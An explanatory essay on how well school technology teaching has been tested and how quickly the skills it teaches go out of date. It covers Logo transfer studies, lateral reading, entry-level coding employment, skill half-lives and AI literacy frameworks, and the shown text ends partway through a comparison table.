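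Programming still had defenders. Martha Ramirez, president of Luehrmann's textbook company, argued that pupils needed to understand the logic inside every computer to adapt software to their own needs. She was disappointed that researchers had not found wider benefits from programming, but said nobody had shown such benefits from other subjects either. She said she didn't use algebra in her work but still thought learning it had helped her.

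Her comparison is fair as far as transfer goes, but later courses in mathematics and science depended on algebra and colleges expected it, while almost nothing else in school depended on BASIC. A review of more than 100 studies of school computing had also found that most pupils in programming courses were not even learning to program.

Schools went on teaching computers as a separate subject. In 1989 a New Hampshire committee proposed dropping the compulsory course, arguing that most pupils were computer literate by grade 9 and that teachers now used computers across the curriculum. The state board rejected the proposal in May 1990 after public hearings. The pupils Joyce tested the following year said they still used computers mostly in computer classes.

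According to Luehrmann, by 2002 the pupils in a typical American computer lab were doing word processing, spreadsheet or graphics assignments for a computer applications class, and they rarely used those programs anywhere else. Ramirez predicted in 1986 that programming would come back into fashion, and it did about thirty years later.

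## Were the teaching methods tested before they spread?

Many schools hoped that programming would teach children to plan, reason and solve problems in any subject, as well as prepare them for computers. In *On the Cognitive Effects of Learning Computer Programming* (1984), Roy Pea and Midian Kurland of Bank Street College of Education in New York reported that several million American schoolchildren were taking programming lessons each year, and that before high school this hope was the main reason for the lessons. They saw no evidence yet that programming improved these skills.

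For centuries, teachers had defended Latin, logic and geometry in the hope that these subjects trained the mind in general. In 1924 the psychologist Edward Thorndike said he had disproved this idea by studying how pupils who had learned Latin did in other subjects.

### What Papert claimed for Logo

Logo, a programming language in which children steer a drawing turtle, came with the largest claims. In *Mindstorms* (1980), Seymour Papert argued that a child who has to explain a task to a computer also learns how she herself thinks. He also suggested that computers could change the order in which children develop. The psychologist Jean Piaget had found that children understand at about seven that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change how many there are, but usually can't list every possible pairing of a set of coloured beads until about twelve. Papert thought this gap of "five years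 or more" might exist only because children grow up with plenty of things to count but few examples of systematic procedures, which computers would supply.

Seymour Papert wanted children to learn without formal lessons. He compared a Logo classroom to a Brazilian samba school, where beginners dance alongside experts. The Logo teacher answers questions, helps when asked and sometimes shows a pupil something interesting, but follows no set syllabus.

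Logo for home and school computers went on sale in 1981 and 1982. By December 1983, the company that marketed it estimated that 200,000 to 250,000 children were using it (Euchner, 1983, *Debate Grows on LOGO's Effect on Thinking Skills*). The Lamplighter School in Dallas had served as a laboratory for the language, and its officials said Logo had helped many pupils develop critical thinking. But they refused to run a formal study because it would have meant keeping a control group away from the computers.

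### Thirty hours of Logo and a list of chores

*Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (Pea and Kurland, 1984) describes the two best-known tests, both held at Bank Street's own private school in Manhattan. In 1981–82 two classes, one of 8- and 9-year-olds and one of 11- and 12-year-olds, each had six computers, about one for every four pupils. Their teachers had trained extensively in Logo and mostly let the children choose their own projects, as Papert recommended. The children programmed for an average of about 30 hours, far more than most American pupils could have done at the time.

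The researchers tested planning, which programmers have to do and which is useful almost everywhere else. They showed each child a transparent map of an imaginary classroom and a list of six chores, such as watering two plants, washing two blackboards and pushing in 17 chairs. The child had to find the shortest route that completed them all, tracing it with a pointer and thinking aloud, and could try as many times as she liked. Doing the chores in the order listed involves a lot of unnecessary walking. A better planner splits up the chores and groups the parts by place, so that she wipes a table and pushes in its chairs on the same visit.

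A perfect route scored 100, and the score fell by one point for every 1% of extra distance. Pea and Kurland tested 32 children early in the year and again four months later. Half were learning Logo, and half were in classes at the same school that did not teach it. Children improved from their first plan to their last, and older children did better than younger ones, so the task could evidently detect differences in planning. But the Logo pupils did not score significantly higher than the others, and recordings of the children thinking aloud showed no difference in how the two groups approached the task.

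Despite this verdict, the Logo pupils had the higher average in all eight comparisons, which covered the first and last plans from two sessions in each age group. On the final plan, the younger Logo pupils averaged 86.4 and the younger controls 67.4. With only eight children in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Even a real gap would not prove much, because the researchers had picked Logo pupils who were already spending a lot of time on the computers, and those pupils were also ahead in the first session.

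The next year the researchers made the task more like programming. Children commanded a one-armed robot on a screen with instructions such as PICK UP THE SPONGE, and the computer rejected impossible moves and reported how long each plan would take. This time the researchers chose pupils at random from within the classes and tested 64 at the end of the year. The teachers also taught Logo more directly. The best possible plan took 15 minutes. On their third attempt the Logo pupils' plans averaged about 19.4 minutes, and the other pupils' averaged about 18.9. Pea and Kurland had also predicted that programmers would check their work more, think longer before starting and improve a plan bit by bit instead of beginning again, but they found none of these differences.

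Pea and Kurland suggested that Logo might be a poor tool for the purpose, that 30 hours might be too few, or that children might need a teacher to show them how to plan. They thought the lack of teaching was the most likely cause. They believed programming could plausibly improve thinking when a teacher makes the connection, but schools had bought Logo on the stronger promise that it would improve thinking.

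Another reason the skill did not transfer is that most of the pupils had not learned much programming. In a separate Bank Street study, children who had used Logo for 25 to 29 hours took a programming test marked out of 100. Euchner reported that they averaged 34 and that only 3 of the 50 scored above 75. Some of the best programmers could not explain instructions in their own programs.

### Two years of programming in high school

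Kurland, Pea and colleagues (*A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills*, 1986) tried again with older pupils, who should have learned more that they could transfer to other tasks. They followed 15 pupils at a large city high school through a second year of programming, with daily classes and an outstanding teacher. They compared them with 13 pupils who had stopped after one year and 16 who had never programmed. At the end of the year, the programmers did no better than the comparison groups at algebra, planning, following complicated rules or finding mistakes in a set of driving directions.

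The pupils who programmed did do better on a task that resembled programming, in which pupils had to design an efficient procedure from a short list of permitted steps. Of the 14 programmers who took it, 8 produced a design that worked or had only a few flaws, compared with 5 of the 28 other pupils. Psychologists call this near transfer, because the new task looks like the one the pupils practised. Far transfer, which schools hoped for, means using the same reasoning on a task that looks quite different.

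Even near transfer was patchy. Only one of the programmers' designs would have worked, compared with four by the other pupils. After two years, only five programmers could follow the order in which a short Logo program carried out its instructions. Kurland and colleagues concluded that settling the question of far transfer required studying pupils who had really learned to program, and that schools found it hard to teach pupils to that level.

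### A trial that found gains, and Papert's objection

*Effects of computer programming on young children's cognition* (Clements and Gullo, 1984) reported better results with a smaller group. Eighteen first graders were randomly assigned to 12 weeks of either programming or computer-assisted instruction. The programmers scored higher on reflectivity (thinking before answering), divergent thinking (producing many different ideas) and awareness of their own thinking. They were also better at describing directions, a skill close to steering a turtle. The two groups did equally well on tests of general cognitive development, the subject of Papert's boldest claim.

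Papert thought the Bank Street researchers had asked the wrong question. In an April 1984 speech, which appears in The Daily Papert's *New Theories for New Learnings* (2026), he called questions about "the effect" of the computer on children "totally meaningless". He saw the same mistake in New Math, when people spent years arguing about how learning set theory affects number skills.

Papert gave the full argument in *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking* (1987), an article in *Educational Researcher*. Nobody asks whether wood produces good houses, he wrote, because that depends on the carpenter. He argued that an experiment that changes one thing and keeps everything else the same suits a drug but not Logo, whose value depends on what teachers and pupils do with it. In his view, keeping the rest of the classroom unchanged prevents the changes that would make Logo matter.

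Papert described a science class at the Computer School, a public junior high school in New York, where George Franz had pupils build devices to measure time. Some used running sand, some made pendulums and some wrote clocks in Logo. The Logo clocks made the class more curious about calibration, and a few pupils learned to use variables because their clocks needed them. In another school he described, pupils sat with their backs to the teacher and learned Logo commands in a fixed order. Papert saw no point in looking for one effect common to both schools.

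He also objected to testing children's planning. Some children plan a program before writing it, but many work by feel. He thought Logo benefited those children by letting them do mathematics in their own way, which a planning test would miss.

Pea replied in the same journal later in 1987, according to Stanford University, where he went on to work. The 1984 report had already answered part of the objection. Logo's advocates claimed that better thinking would appear by itself and carry over to other activities, so it was fair to look for it in a different activity. The Bank Street teachers had also run their classes much as Papert advised, at least in the first year.

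Papert was right that a negative result from one school is weak evidence about Logo elsewhere, but he relied on the same kind of experiment when he liked the outcome. He praised Clements and Gullo for using a wide range of tests, which he said gave them a much better chance of a positive result. Using more tests also raises the risk of a false positive. With ten unrelated tests, each with a one-in-twenty risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one is 40%. Clements and Gullo found several differences, so luck probably doesn't explain them all, but 18 children are too few to show how large the gains were.

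The bigger problem is that Papert's argument makes it hard for any result to count against Logo. He treated the gains at Kent State University, where Clements and Gullo worked, as useful evidence about some Logo classrooms, but blamed the lack of gains at Bank Street on the researchers. An administrator deciding whether to buy Logo needed to know what would happen in an ordinary school, which might not have a teacher like Franz.

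Later work gave some support to both sides. Clements (1990), in *Metacomponential Development in a Logo Programming Environment*, again found gains from Logo and attributed them partly to explicit and thorough teaching, as Pea and Kurland would have expected. But he thought Logo might do less for planning than for the way children picture a problem, which would support Papert's point about the choice of test.

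### What the pooled studies show

Researchers have since combined the results of many small studies. In 1991 Yuen-Kuang Liao and George Bright pooled 65 and found that pupils who had learned to program did better on tests of thinking by about 0.4 standard deviations. The best modern review, by Ronny Scherer, Fazilat Siddiq and Bárbara Sánchez Viveros in 2019, covers 105 studies. It found that learning to program improved programming skills by 0.75 standard deviations and other skills by 0.47. The second effect would put the average pupil who had learned to program ahead of about two-thirds of those who hadn't. Among the other skills, the gains were largest in creative thinking, mathematics and awareness of one's own thinking, and smallest in school achievement and literacy.

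This makes the Bank Street results look less damning, because Pea and Kurland could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. If the true effect on planning was 0.47, a comparison of 32 pupils with 32 others would detect it roughly a little less than half the time at the usual 5% significance threshold, and about a quarter of the time at the stricter 1% threshold they used.

The pooled figure probably overstates the benefit of programming, however. Scherer and colleagues found smaller effects when the comparison group also did a special activity, so part of the gain may come from taking any new and interesting course. Published studies also showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published. The evidence now supports a real but modest benefit, far smaller than Papert's five years.

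Researchers tested Logo quickly. The first Bank Street results came out in 1983, about a year after the Apple version went on sale, but by then 200,000 children were already using Logo. The tests were too small to settle whether teaching with Logo worked. The first large pooled result came out in 1991, eight years after Logo had become common. By that time, American schools had largely replaced programming with office software.

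### A checklist for web pages

The gap between a method's spread and its testing was longer for web literacy, the ability to judge what one finds online. In 2004 Sarah Blakeslee, a librarian at California State University, Chico, published the CRAAP test, a deliberately memorable acronym for five things to check: currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Students ask when a page was last updated, whether it answers their question, who wrote it, what evidence it gives and why it exists. University libraries put the list on their websites, and many schools used it too.

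The checklist often works for a page by an honest author, but most of the answers come from the page itself, and its owner decides what it says. The Stanford education professor Sam Wineburg gives an example in a podcast that Peterkin (2025) introduced in *Digital literacy in the AI era (Part 1)*. The website of the International Life Sciences Institute offers health information, scientific reports, a scientific board and a peer-reviewed journal. A student using the checklist would probably approve it, but a quick search elsewhere shows that soft-drink, confectionery and agricultural companies fund the institute.

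Some librarians saw the problem early. The year Blakeslee published her test, Marc Meola argued in a library journal that his colleagues should drop checklists and teach students to compare sources. He made a good argument but ran no experiment to support it, and the checklists kept spreading.

### How fact-checkers read

In 2017 Wineburg and his Stanford colleague Sarah McGrew published a study of how skilled people judge websites. They asked 45 people to think aloud as they worked online: 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. In one task, participants compared two articles on bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the other from the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.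 Both sites looked professional, and the names are easy to confuse.

All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy the more reliable source, compared with half of the historians and only a fifth of the students. The historians and students mostly stayed on each site and read it closely, noting its layout, references and "About" page. The fact-checkers looked at an unfamiliar site for a few seconds, then opened several new tabs and searched for the organisation's name. Wineburg and McGrew called this lateral reading, because the reader moves sideways across tabs instead of down the page. The fact-checkers also read through the search results before clicking on one.

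Wineburg calls the habit behind this "critical ignoring". A reader who doesn't know a subject can't judge an article on it well, however carefully she reads, so she should spend her limited time finding out who is behind the article. Wikipedia is often a good place to start, partly because of the references at the bottom of the page.

The study's tasks suited fact-checkers better than historians, because judging unfamiliar sources quickly is a fact-checker's job. The researchers also didn't compare pupils who had learned the CRAAP test with pupils who hadn't, and a habit that works for professionals might be hard to teach to teenagers.

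### Trials in classrooms

Researchers tested the teaching soon afterwards. In 2019 McGrew, Wineburg and three colleagues reported a small trial with 67 university students. Those who had two 75-minute lessons in judging online sources improved more than those who had only their usual course.

A larger trial followed in the public schools of Lincoln, Nebraska, where teachers gave six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading in a government course the district already required. Wineburg and colleagues compared 271 pupils who had the lessons with 228 in ordinary government classes, testing both groups on the live internet before and after. Their results, published in 2022, showed that the pupils who had the lessons improved significantly more. In the podcast Peterkin introduced, Wineburg puts their improvement at 40%.

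That is promising for five hours of lessons, though pupils who start with a low score can improve by 40% and still score low. Wineburg calls the trial randomised, but the published account describes a matched control group, which is weaker evidence because the classes may have differed in other ways. The comparison classes did not study the CRAAP test, so the trial shows that lateral reading is better than no special teaching, but not how much better it is than the checklist.

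Lateral reading had an easier test to pass than Logo. Wineburg's team taught pupils to check websites and then tested them on checking websites, so the lessons only had to produce near transfer. Near transfer is also what pupils need here, since they will meet much the same task when they go online. Hardly any of them manage it without lessons. In a study published in 2021, the team gave 3,446 high school pupils an internet connection and a grainy Facebook video that supposedly showed cheating in the 2016 Democratic primaries. Only three pupils found out that the video came from Russia, which they could do by searching in another tab.

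Opening another tab to check a claim helps only if it leads to a more knowledgeable source. Wineburg asked ChatGPT to verify a supposed quotation about Japan's readiness to surrender before the atomic bombs. Its answer repeated the quotation word for word and attributed it to Japanese communications, which he knew was false.

The CRAAP test came out 13 years before Wineburg and McGrew's comparison and 15 years before the first trial of lessons based on that comparison. Nobody recorded when the test became common. If 2010 is a fair guess, schools and libraries used it widely for about seven years before anyone had good evidence on whether people should judge a page by its own features.

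Lateral reading was first tested at about the time free lessons became available, and it has spread much less than the history lessons. Wineburg's Digital Inquiry Group counted more than a million downloads of its history materials in a year and 67,000 of its digital literacy materials. He attributes the difference to the school timetable, which includes history but no time for teaching pupils to judge what they see online.

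## How quickly do taught technology skills go out of date?

Some promoters of school computers thought programming was already past its peak when American states began to require it. In January 1986 David Moursund, who ran the International Council for Computers in Education and so had no reason to talk the subject down, told Snider that the amount of programming taught in schools "may well have peaked". He was right. Schools turned to ready-made software, and pupils who knew BASIC's commands had little further use for them.

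More advanced pupils fared only a little better. The College Board's Advanced Placement computer science exam first used Pascal, then switched to C++ in 1999 and to Java in 2004. The first pupils to take it could still use the ideas they had learned, but the exam's programming language had changed twice.

### Office software in English schools

England's next generation of computer lessons was based on a curriculum that named no products. The national curriculum of 1989 made information technology compulsory for the first time, according to *Early Uses of Computers in Schools in the United Kingdom* (Passey, 2014). The 1990 version required pupils to "communicate and handle information", build and test models of real or imaginary situations, and measure and control physical variables, none of which is out of date now.

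The taught curriculum was much narrower. Before 1989, mathematics teachers had mostly used small single-purpose programs, such as graph plotters and strategy games. The new requirements pushed them towards spreadsheets and databases, which could serve any subject. Many teachers also lacked the training for anything ambitious, though they could still show a class which menu to open. One writer whom Passey quotes thought the demands on primary teachers' computer skills were "in the short term, quite impossible to meet".

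By the 2000s the subject was called information and communication technology (ICT), and pupils spent much of it on word processing, slides and spreadsheets, usually in Microsoft's programs. In January 2012 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reported in *Shut Down or Restart?* that many pupils learned little beyond how to use a word processor or a database. It blamed a shortage of specialist teachers and a curriculum so broad that non-specialists could reduce it to the lowest level. The same broad wording had kept the curriculum from going out of date.

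Unlike BASIC's commands, office software did not become obsolete. When Microsoft replaced the menus in Word and Excel with a ribbon of buttons in 2007, anyone who had memorised a route through the menus had to relearn it. But the formula =SUM(B2:B9) still adds up a column in Excel and its rivals. The lessons lost value mainly because pupils were learning the same skills at home, though employers still wanted them.

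The computing curriculum that replaced ICT in September 2014 put programming and the principles of computer science first. Ministers again changed the content before they had enough teachers trained to teach it. In 2017 the Royal Society found that more than half of English secondary schools did not offer the computer science GCSE, the exam pupils take at 16. The government's national centre for training computing teachers opened in 2018, four years after the lessons began. In November 2025 ministers announced that they would replace the GCSE with a broader one in computing.

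### The promise of a coding job

In the 2010s, American campaigners wanted every child to learn to code. The non-profit Code.org began its Hour of Code, a one-hour introduction for schools, in December 2013. In January 2016 President Obama asked Congress for $4 billion to bring computer science to all pupils, but Congress did not provide it. The campaigners talked about creativity and understanding the modern world, but the argument that reached parents was the 1980s one that programmers would always find work.

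For a while, computer science students were getting job offers without applying, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). Advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022. Colleges expanded to meet the demand. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024 (MarketWatch, 2026).

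A student who tried the first Hour of Code at fourteen and went on to a computer science degree would have graduated in about 2021, near the peak of the boom. One who took the same path at fourteen in 2018 would have graduated in 2026, when about 7.1% of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates were unemployed. Philosophy and art history graduates had higher employment rates than they did.

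Students have reacted quickly. The number of undergraduates in computer and information sciences at American four-year colleges fell by 8.1% in the 2025–26 academic year, from 659,700 to 606,100, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026). DoNews also summarised a study in which the economist Jacob Light of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that enrolment in computer science courses fell by an average of 4.6%, the first decline in about twenty years. Light did not establish that AI had caused the decline. Stanford University awarded 70 fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than the year before, a drop of almost 14% (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 of this year's final-year students are majoring in computer science, compared with 34 of the students a year behind them.

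Students who avoided computer science in 2025 are making the same kind of bet as those who rushed into it. They will graduate in about 2029, and nobody knows what employers will want then.

### Who stopped hiring beginners, and why

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million of its records a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. After ChatGPT came out, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a gap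 of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Software development is one of the occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly, shows that employment has fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25 and slightly among those in their late twenties and early thirties, while it has grown among older developers. Across the exposed occupations, young people's employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, and layoffs did not increase.

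Researchers dispute how much of this AI caused. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings descriptive and make no causal claim, but some of their evidence does point to AI. The gap remains when they leave out computer occupations and technology firms, and it is concentrated in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI instead of working through them with it. It also kept widening long after interest rates, a popular rival explanation, had peaked. Their *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) argues that higher interest rates affect hiring in general but do not explain why beginners in particular lost out.

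Three of the study's checks weaken the case. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs was already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrank the difference between the most and least exposed groups from about 18 percentage points to 9, which is only marginally significant. That last result is hard to interpret. Something else may be hurting graduate jobs in general, or AI may be hurting them because graduates do the kind of work it does best. The Stanford lab says that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier falls probably had other causes.

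Hollingsworth and Forster also attribute part of the unemployment among new programming graduates to a simpler cause, the huge numbers who enrolled during the boom. In *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports figures from the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code showing that advertisements for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years. Four years before 2026 was 2022, when advertisements on Indeed peaked, so some of the fall is a return from an unusual high. But pay for senior developers rose sharply, which a general slump in the industry would not easily produce.

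TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, is more optimistic. It argues that when automation makes software cheaper and better, customers want more of it, and if demand grows enough, firms employ more developers. Job totals are consistent with this so far. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, found that the number of Americans in programming-heavy jobs was still growing. But the growth rate was just under 5% a year before ChatGPT and has nearly halved since, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Crane and Soto found that slowdowns in the industries where coders work did not account for the change.

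AI has therefore probably reduced the demand for beginners, though nobody can yet separate the size of its effect from that of the end of the hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest this may be because AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from a textbook, than tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from colleagues. A programming course mostly teaches codified knowledge. Beginners used to gain tacit knowledge in the junior jobs that are now harder to get.

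### Earnings where skills change fast

Computing skills were going out of date well before AI could write code. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) measured how fast by comparing nearly 23 million American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019, which named about 15,000 different skills. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been absent or at most a twentieth as common in 2007. They counted it as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had vanished or become at most a fifth as common by 2019. They compared advertisements for the same occupation by the same employer in the same city, so that changes in which firms were advertising would not distort the result.

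In 2019, employers asked for at least one new skill in 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs, compared with fewer than 20% in education and law. About 16% of the computer and mathematical advertisements in 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, which programmers used for website animations. Python was among the fastest-growing software skills. Employers asked for new skills as often in technical jobs for people with twelve years' experience as in jobs for beginners, so older workers could not avoid the change.

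Deming and Noray used census survey data from 2009 to 2017 to compare the pay of college graduates aged 23 to 50. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than graduates of most other subjects at the start of their careers, but 33% more by age 50. The advantage for business graduates fell from 38% to 20%. The relative pay of science and social science graduates rose with age.

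Their explanation is that pay depends on how fast workers learn and how fast their skills go out of date. Workers gain skill each year on the job, but some of the tasks also change, and experience with the old ones stops counting. If a fifth of the tasks in a career were new each year, experience would accumulate slowly, and a young graduate who had just learned the latest tools could nearly match someone with ten years' experience. The faster the tasks change, the less pay rises with experience.

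The decline in the earnings premium is tied more to the jobs than to the degrees. Graduates of other subjects who worked in computing or engineering started with a premium of about 40%, which halved within a decade. Computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other fields saw their advantage grow. Either they had learned something at college that kept its value in jobs without fast-changing tools, or they were abler to begin with, which Deming and Noray could not rule out.

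People still quote a more alarming figure from an earlier version of the research. *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018) reported that the return to an applied degree in science or technology fell by more than half in the first ten years. In the final article, the computer science and engineering premium falls by about a quarter over a whole career. Even at 50, these graduates earn a third more than most others, so someone who studied computing in 1990 still made a good choice, even though the tools went out of date.

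This evidence compares people of different ages in the same few years, so it assumes that today's fifty-year-olds show what today's graduates will face. The data also end in 2019 or earlier, before AI could do much of a beginner's work.

### General or vocational schooling

In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015) asked the same question about whole school systems. A vocational course prepares pupils for a particular trade, while a general one teaches broad knowledge, mathematics and language. Vocational pupils should find work more easily at first, but lose that advantage later if their skills go out of date faster.

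The researchers used a survey of adults from the mid-1990s and concentrated on 11 countries with large vocational systems, including Germany, Denmark, Poland and the Netherlands. They looked only at men, because the share of women in paid work had changed so much between generations. People who choose general courses tend to score better on tests than those who choose vocational ones, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Instead, the researchers measured how the employment gap between the groups changed with age.

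At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational education. The gap closed by 2.1 points every ten years, so the two groups were level at about 49, and after that the men with a general education were more likely to have a job. Adjusting for literacy test scores raised the age at which the groups were level to 54. The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where firms train many teenagers as apprentices.

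This method works only if the two kinds of course attracted the same sorts of people in each generation. Two further tests support the result. In German data the pattern held within groups of similar occupations even when physically demanding ones were excluded, so physical wear does not explain it. In Austria the researchers looked at workers who lost their jobs because a plant closed, not because they wanted to retire. Blue-collar workers, who had more vocational training, found new work more often than white-collar workers when they were young and less often when they were over 50. In the apprenticeship countries, men with a general education also received more training as they got older, which may partly explain how they kept up.

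If the basic estimate holds for every year from 20 to 65, the vocational group spends about seven months longer in work than the general-education group, because its advantage comes first and lasts nearly thirty years. That rough sum ignores pay, and Hanushek and his co-authors trust their estimate of the early advantage less than their estimate of how it fades. Still, a government worried about youth unemployment might reasonably choose apprenticeships, though that choice gets worse if technology starts to change faster than it did for men who left school in the 1950s and 1960s.

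### Where the "half-life of skills" comes from

Business reports often state that a skill now has a half-life of five years, or two and a half in technical fields. Harvard Business Review printed both figures in 2023. Consultants usually trace the five-year figure to *A New Culture of Learning* (2011) by Douglas Thomas and John Seely Brown, which is a short book about play, online communities and learning, not a study of the labour market.

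In 1972 the psychologist Samuel Dubin defined the half-life of a professional's training as the time after which new developments have left people roughly half as competent as they were when they graduated. Measuring this directly would mean testing the same people for years against a changing standard. One well-known estimate for engineers instead used college catalogues to measure how quickly new courses replaced old ones. This is an imperfect measure, because a college may drop a course when a professor retires, and engineers may go on using what a dropped course taught.

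The job advertisements that Deming and Noray studied allow a rough check of the shorter figure, a half-life of two and a half years. If technical skills lost value at that rate, and employers' demand fell with it, a typical skill from 2007 would have had under 4% of its value left by 2019. Almost every skill would then count as old by their definition. But about 84% of the computer and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed no old skills, even though the average advertisement listed nine skills. Advertisements probably understate the change, since an employer who asked for Java in both years was not asking for quite the same thing. Still, two and a half years cannot be right for technical skills in general. It may be about right for one version of one product, but a single figure for all skills is of little use to anyone planning a course.

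### An illustration: choosing what to teach

The half-life is still useful for reasoning, as long as it isn't mistaken for a measurement. Suppose a school teaches a skill L years after officials choose it, pupils start work S years after the lesson, and the skill loses half its value every H years. The share of its value left when they start work is 2 to the power of −(L + S)/H. The numbers below are invented and assume that pupils start work four years after the lesson (S = 4).

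| Delay before teaching (L) | Half-life of 20 years | Half-life of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 73% | 12.5% |
| 1 year | 84% | 31% |
| None | 87% | 40% |

Cutting the delay from five years to one makes the short-lived tool skill two and a half times as valuable and adds only about 15% to the value of the long-lived one. But the slow school teaching durable knowledge, at 73%, still does far better than the fast school teaching a tool, at 31%.

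The difference is larger over a whole career. In a forty-year working life, the long-lived skill taught after a five-year delay gives the equivalent of about 16 years of use at full value. The short-lived skill gives about half a year, or a little over one year if the school is quick. A tool skill would have to be many times more valuable at first to justify the same lesson time.

Tool skills are therefore best taught shortly before they are used. An employer who trains a new worker on a product six months after choosing it gets 89% of the value, even if the skill has a three-year half-life. Schools can't avoid tools, because pupils need a programming language to write loops and a search engine to check claims, but they can choose current ones and examine pupils on the skills that will last.

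Schools also have more time to test lessons on skills that last. During a two-year trial, a skill with a twenty-year half-life loses about 7% of its value, while one with a three-year half-life loses 37%. Schools could have waited for proper trials of lateral reading, but a course on this year's chatbot might have little left to teach by the time a good trial finished.

The model's most serious fault is that it assumes a smooth decline, whereas AI has advanced in jumps. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors report that AI systems solved 4.4% of one set of software engineering problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. A skill may keep all its value for years and then lose most of it in a few months. Suppose a skill has about a 21% chance each year of becoming worthless. Its average value falls as it would with a three-year half-life, to 12.5% after nine years. But at that point there is a one-in-eight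 chance that the skill has kept its full value, and otherwise it is worth nothing. If a ministry teaches one tool to a whole year group, all the pupils face the same outcome.

No one can know a skill's half-life when choosing to learn it, and some skills gain value at first. The share of science and technology job advertisements asking for machine learning or AI skills rose from 3.9% in 2007 to 20.4% in 2019, so a pupil who learned them early did better than the formula predicts. The formula also treats each skill separately, although knowing one tool can make the next easier to learn. John Horton and Prasanna Tambe found that demand for Flash programmers collapsed after Apple announced it would not support Flash, but the programmers' wages did not fall, because they quickly learned other tools. That study, which Deming and Noray cite, covered people who already had jobs and experience. A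 school leaver who knows one tool and can't find a first job has a much harder time switching.

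## What is being taught as AI literacy, and does it work?

American public schools that once tried to ban chatbots are increasingly teaching pupils about them, usually under the name "AI literacy". In *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, Gecker and Bynum (2026) of the Associated Press found no single definition of the term and no agreed way to teach it.

Sam Wineburg, who compared fact-checkers with historians and students, doubts that anyone knows what AI literacy means. According to the notes to the January podcast episode *AI Literacy Part 1 "Where Angels Fear to Tread" with Sam Wineburg* (TeachLab, 2026), he thinks schools that rush out literacy guidelines may repeat the mistakes many made with checklists for web pages. Governments have published several definitions since then, so his doubt is now easier to check.

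### The official definitions

The European Commission and the OECD published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025 and the final version in June 2026. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* defines AI literacy as the "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. Under the framework, pupils should be able to engage with AI, create with it, manage it and shape it, and think critically about its benefits, risks and ethical implications.

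The OECD and European Union's framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), divides AI literacy into 19 competences, with classroom activities at three levels. In one activity, pupils receive an AI's restaurant recommendations for a tourist visiting their town and use other sources to find out which are outdated or invented. In another, the teacher names an everyday task and pupils walk to a corner of the room labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure", then defend their choice. In the most technical activities, pupils design an AI system, such as one that warns people with asthma about local health risks.

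Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that more than 2,000 people commented on the draft. The final version includes activities that need no computer and puts more weight on deciding when not to use AI.

American federal policy on AI literacy began with *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, an executive order that President Trump signed in April 2025. It committed the government to promoting "AI literacy and proficiency" and directed agencies to favour AI in teacher-training grants, but it defined AI and not AI literacy.

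The definition came a year later, in the U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026). Most of it matches, word for word, the European draft quoted in TeachAI's *Do Our Students Have the Knowledge and Skills that Matter*. The department added civic awareness, ethical reasoning, social inquiry and creativity, but dropped the word "ethical" from "ethical implications". It kept the draft's aim that pupils should "design" AI. Five weeks after the American definition took effect, the Europeans published their final version, which replaced "design" with "shape".

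*The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, issued in the United States in February 2026, has a narrower purpose. It defines AI literacy as a basic ability to use and evaluate AI responsibly. It focuses on generative AI because that is what most people at work now mean by "AI". It advises workers to begin by trying an AI tool on routine tasks, such as drafting emails, and comparing the results with their own work.

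| | Commission and OECD | US Education Department | US Labor Department |
|---|---|---|---|
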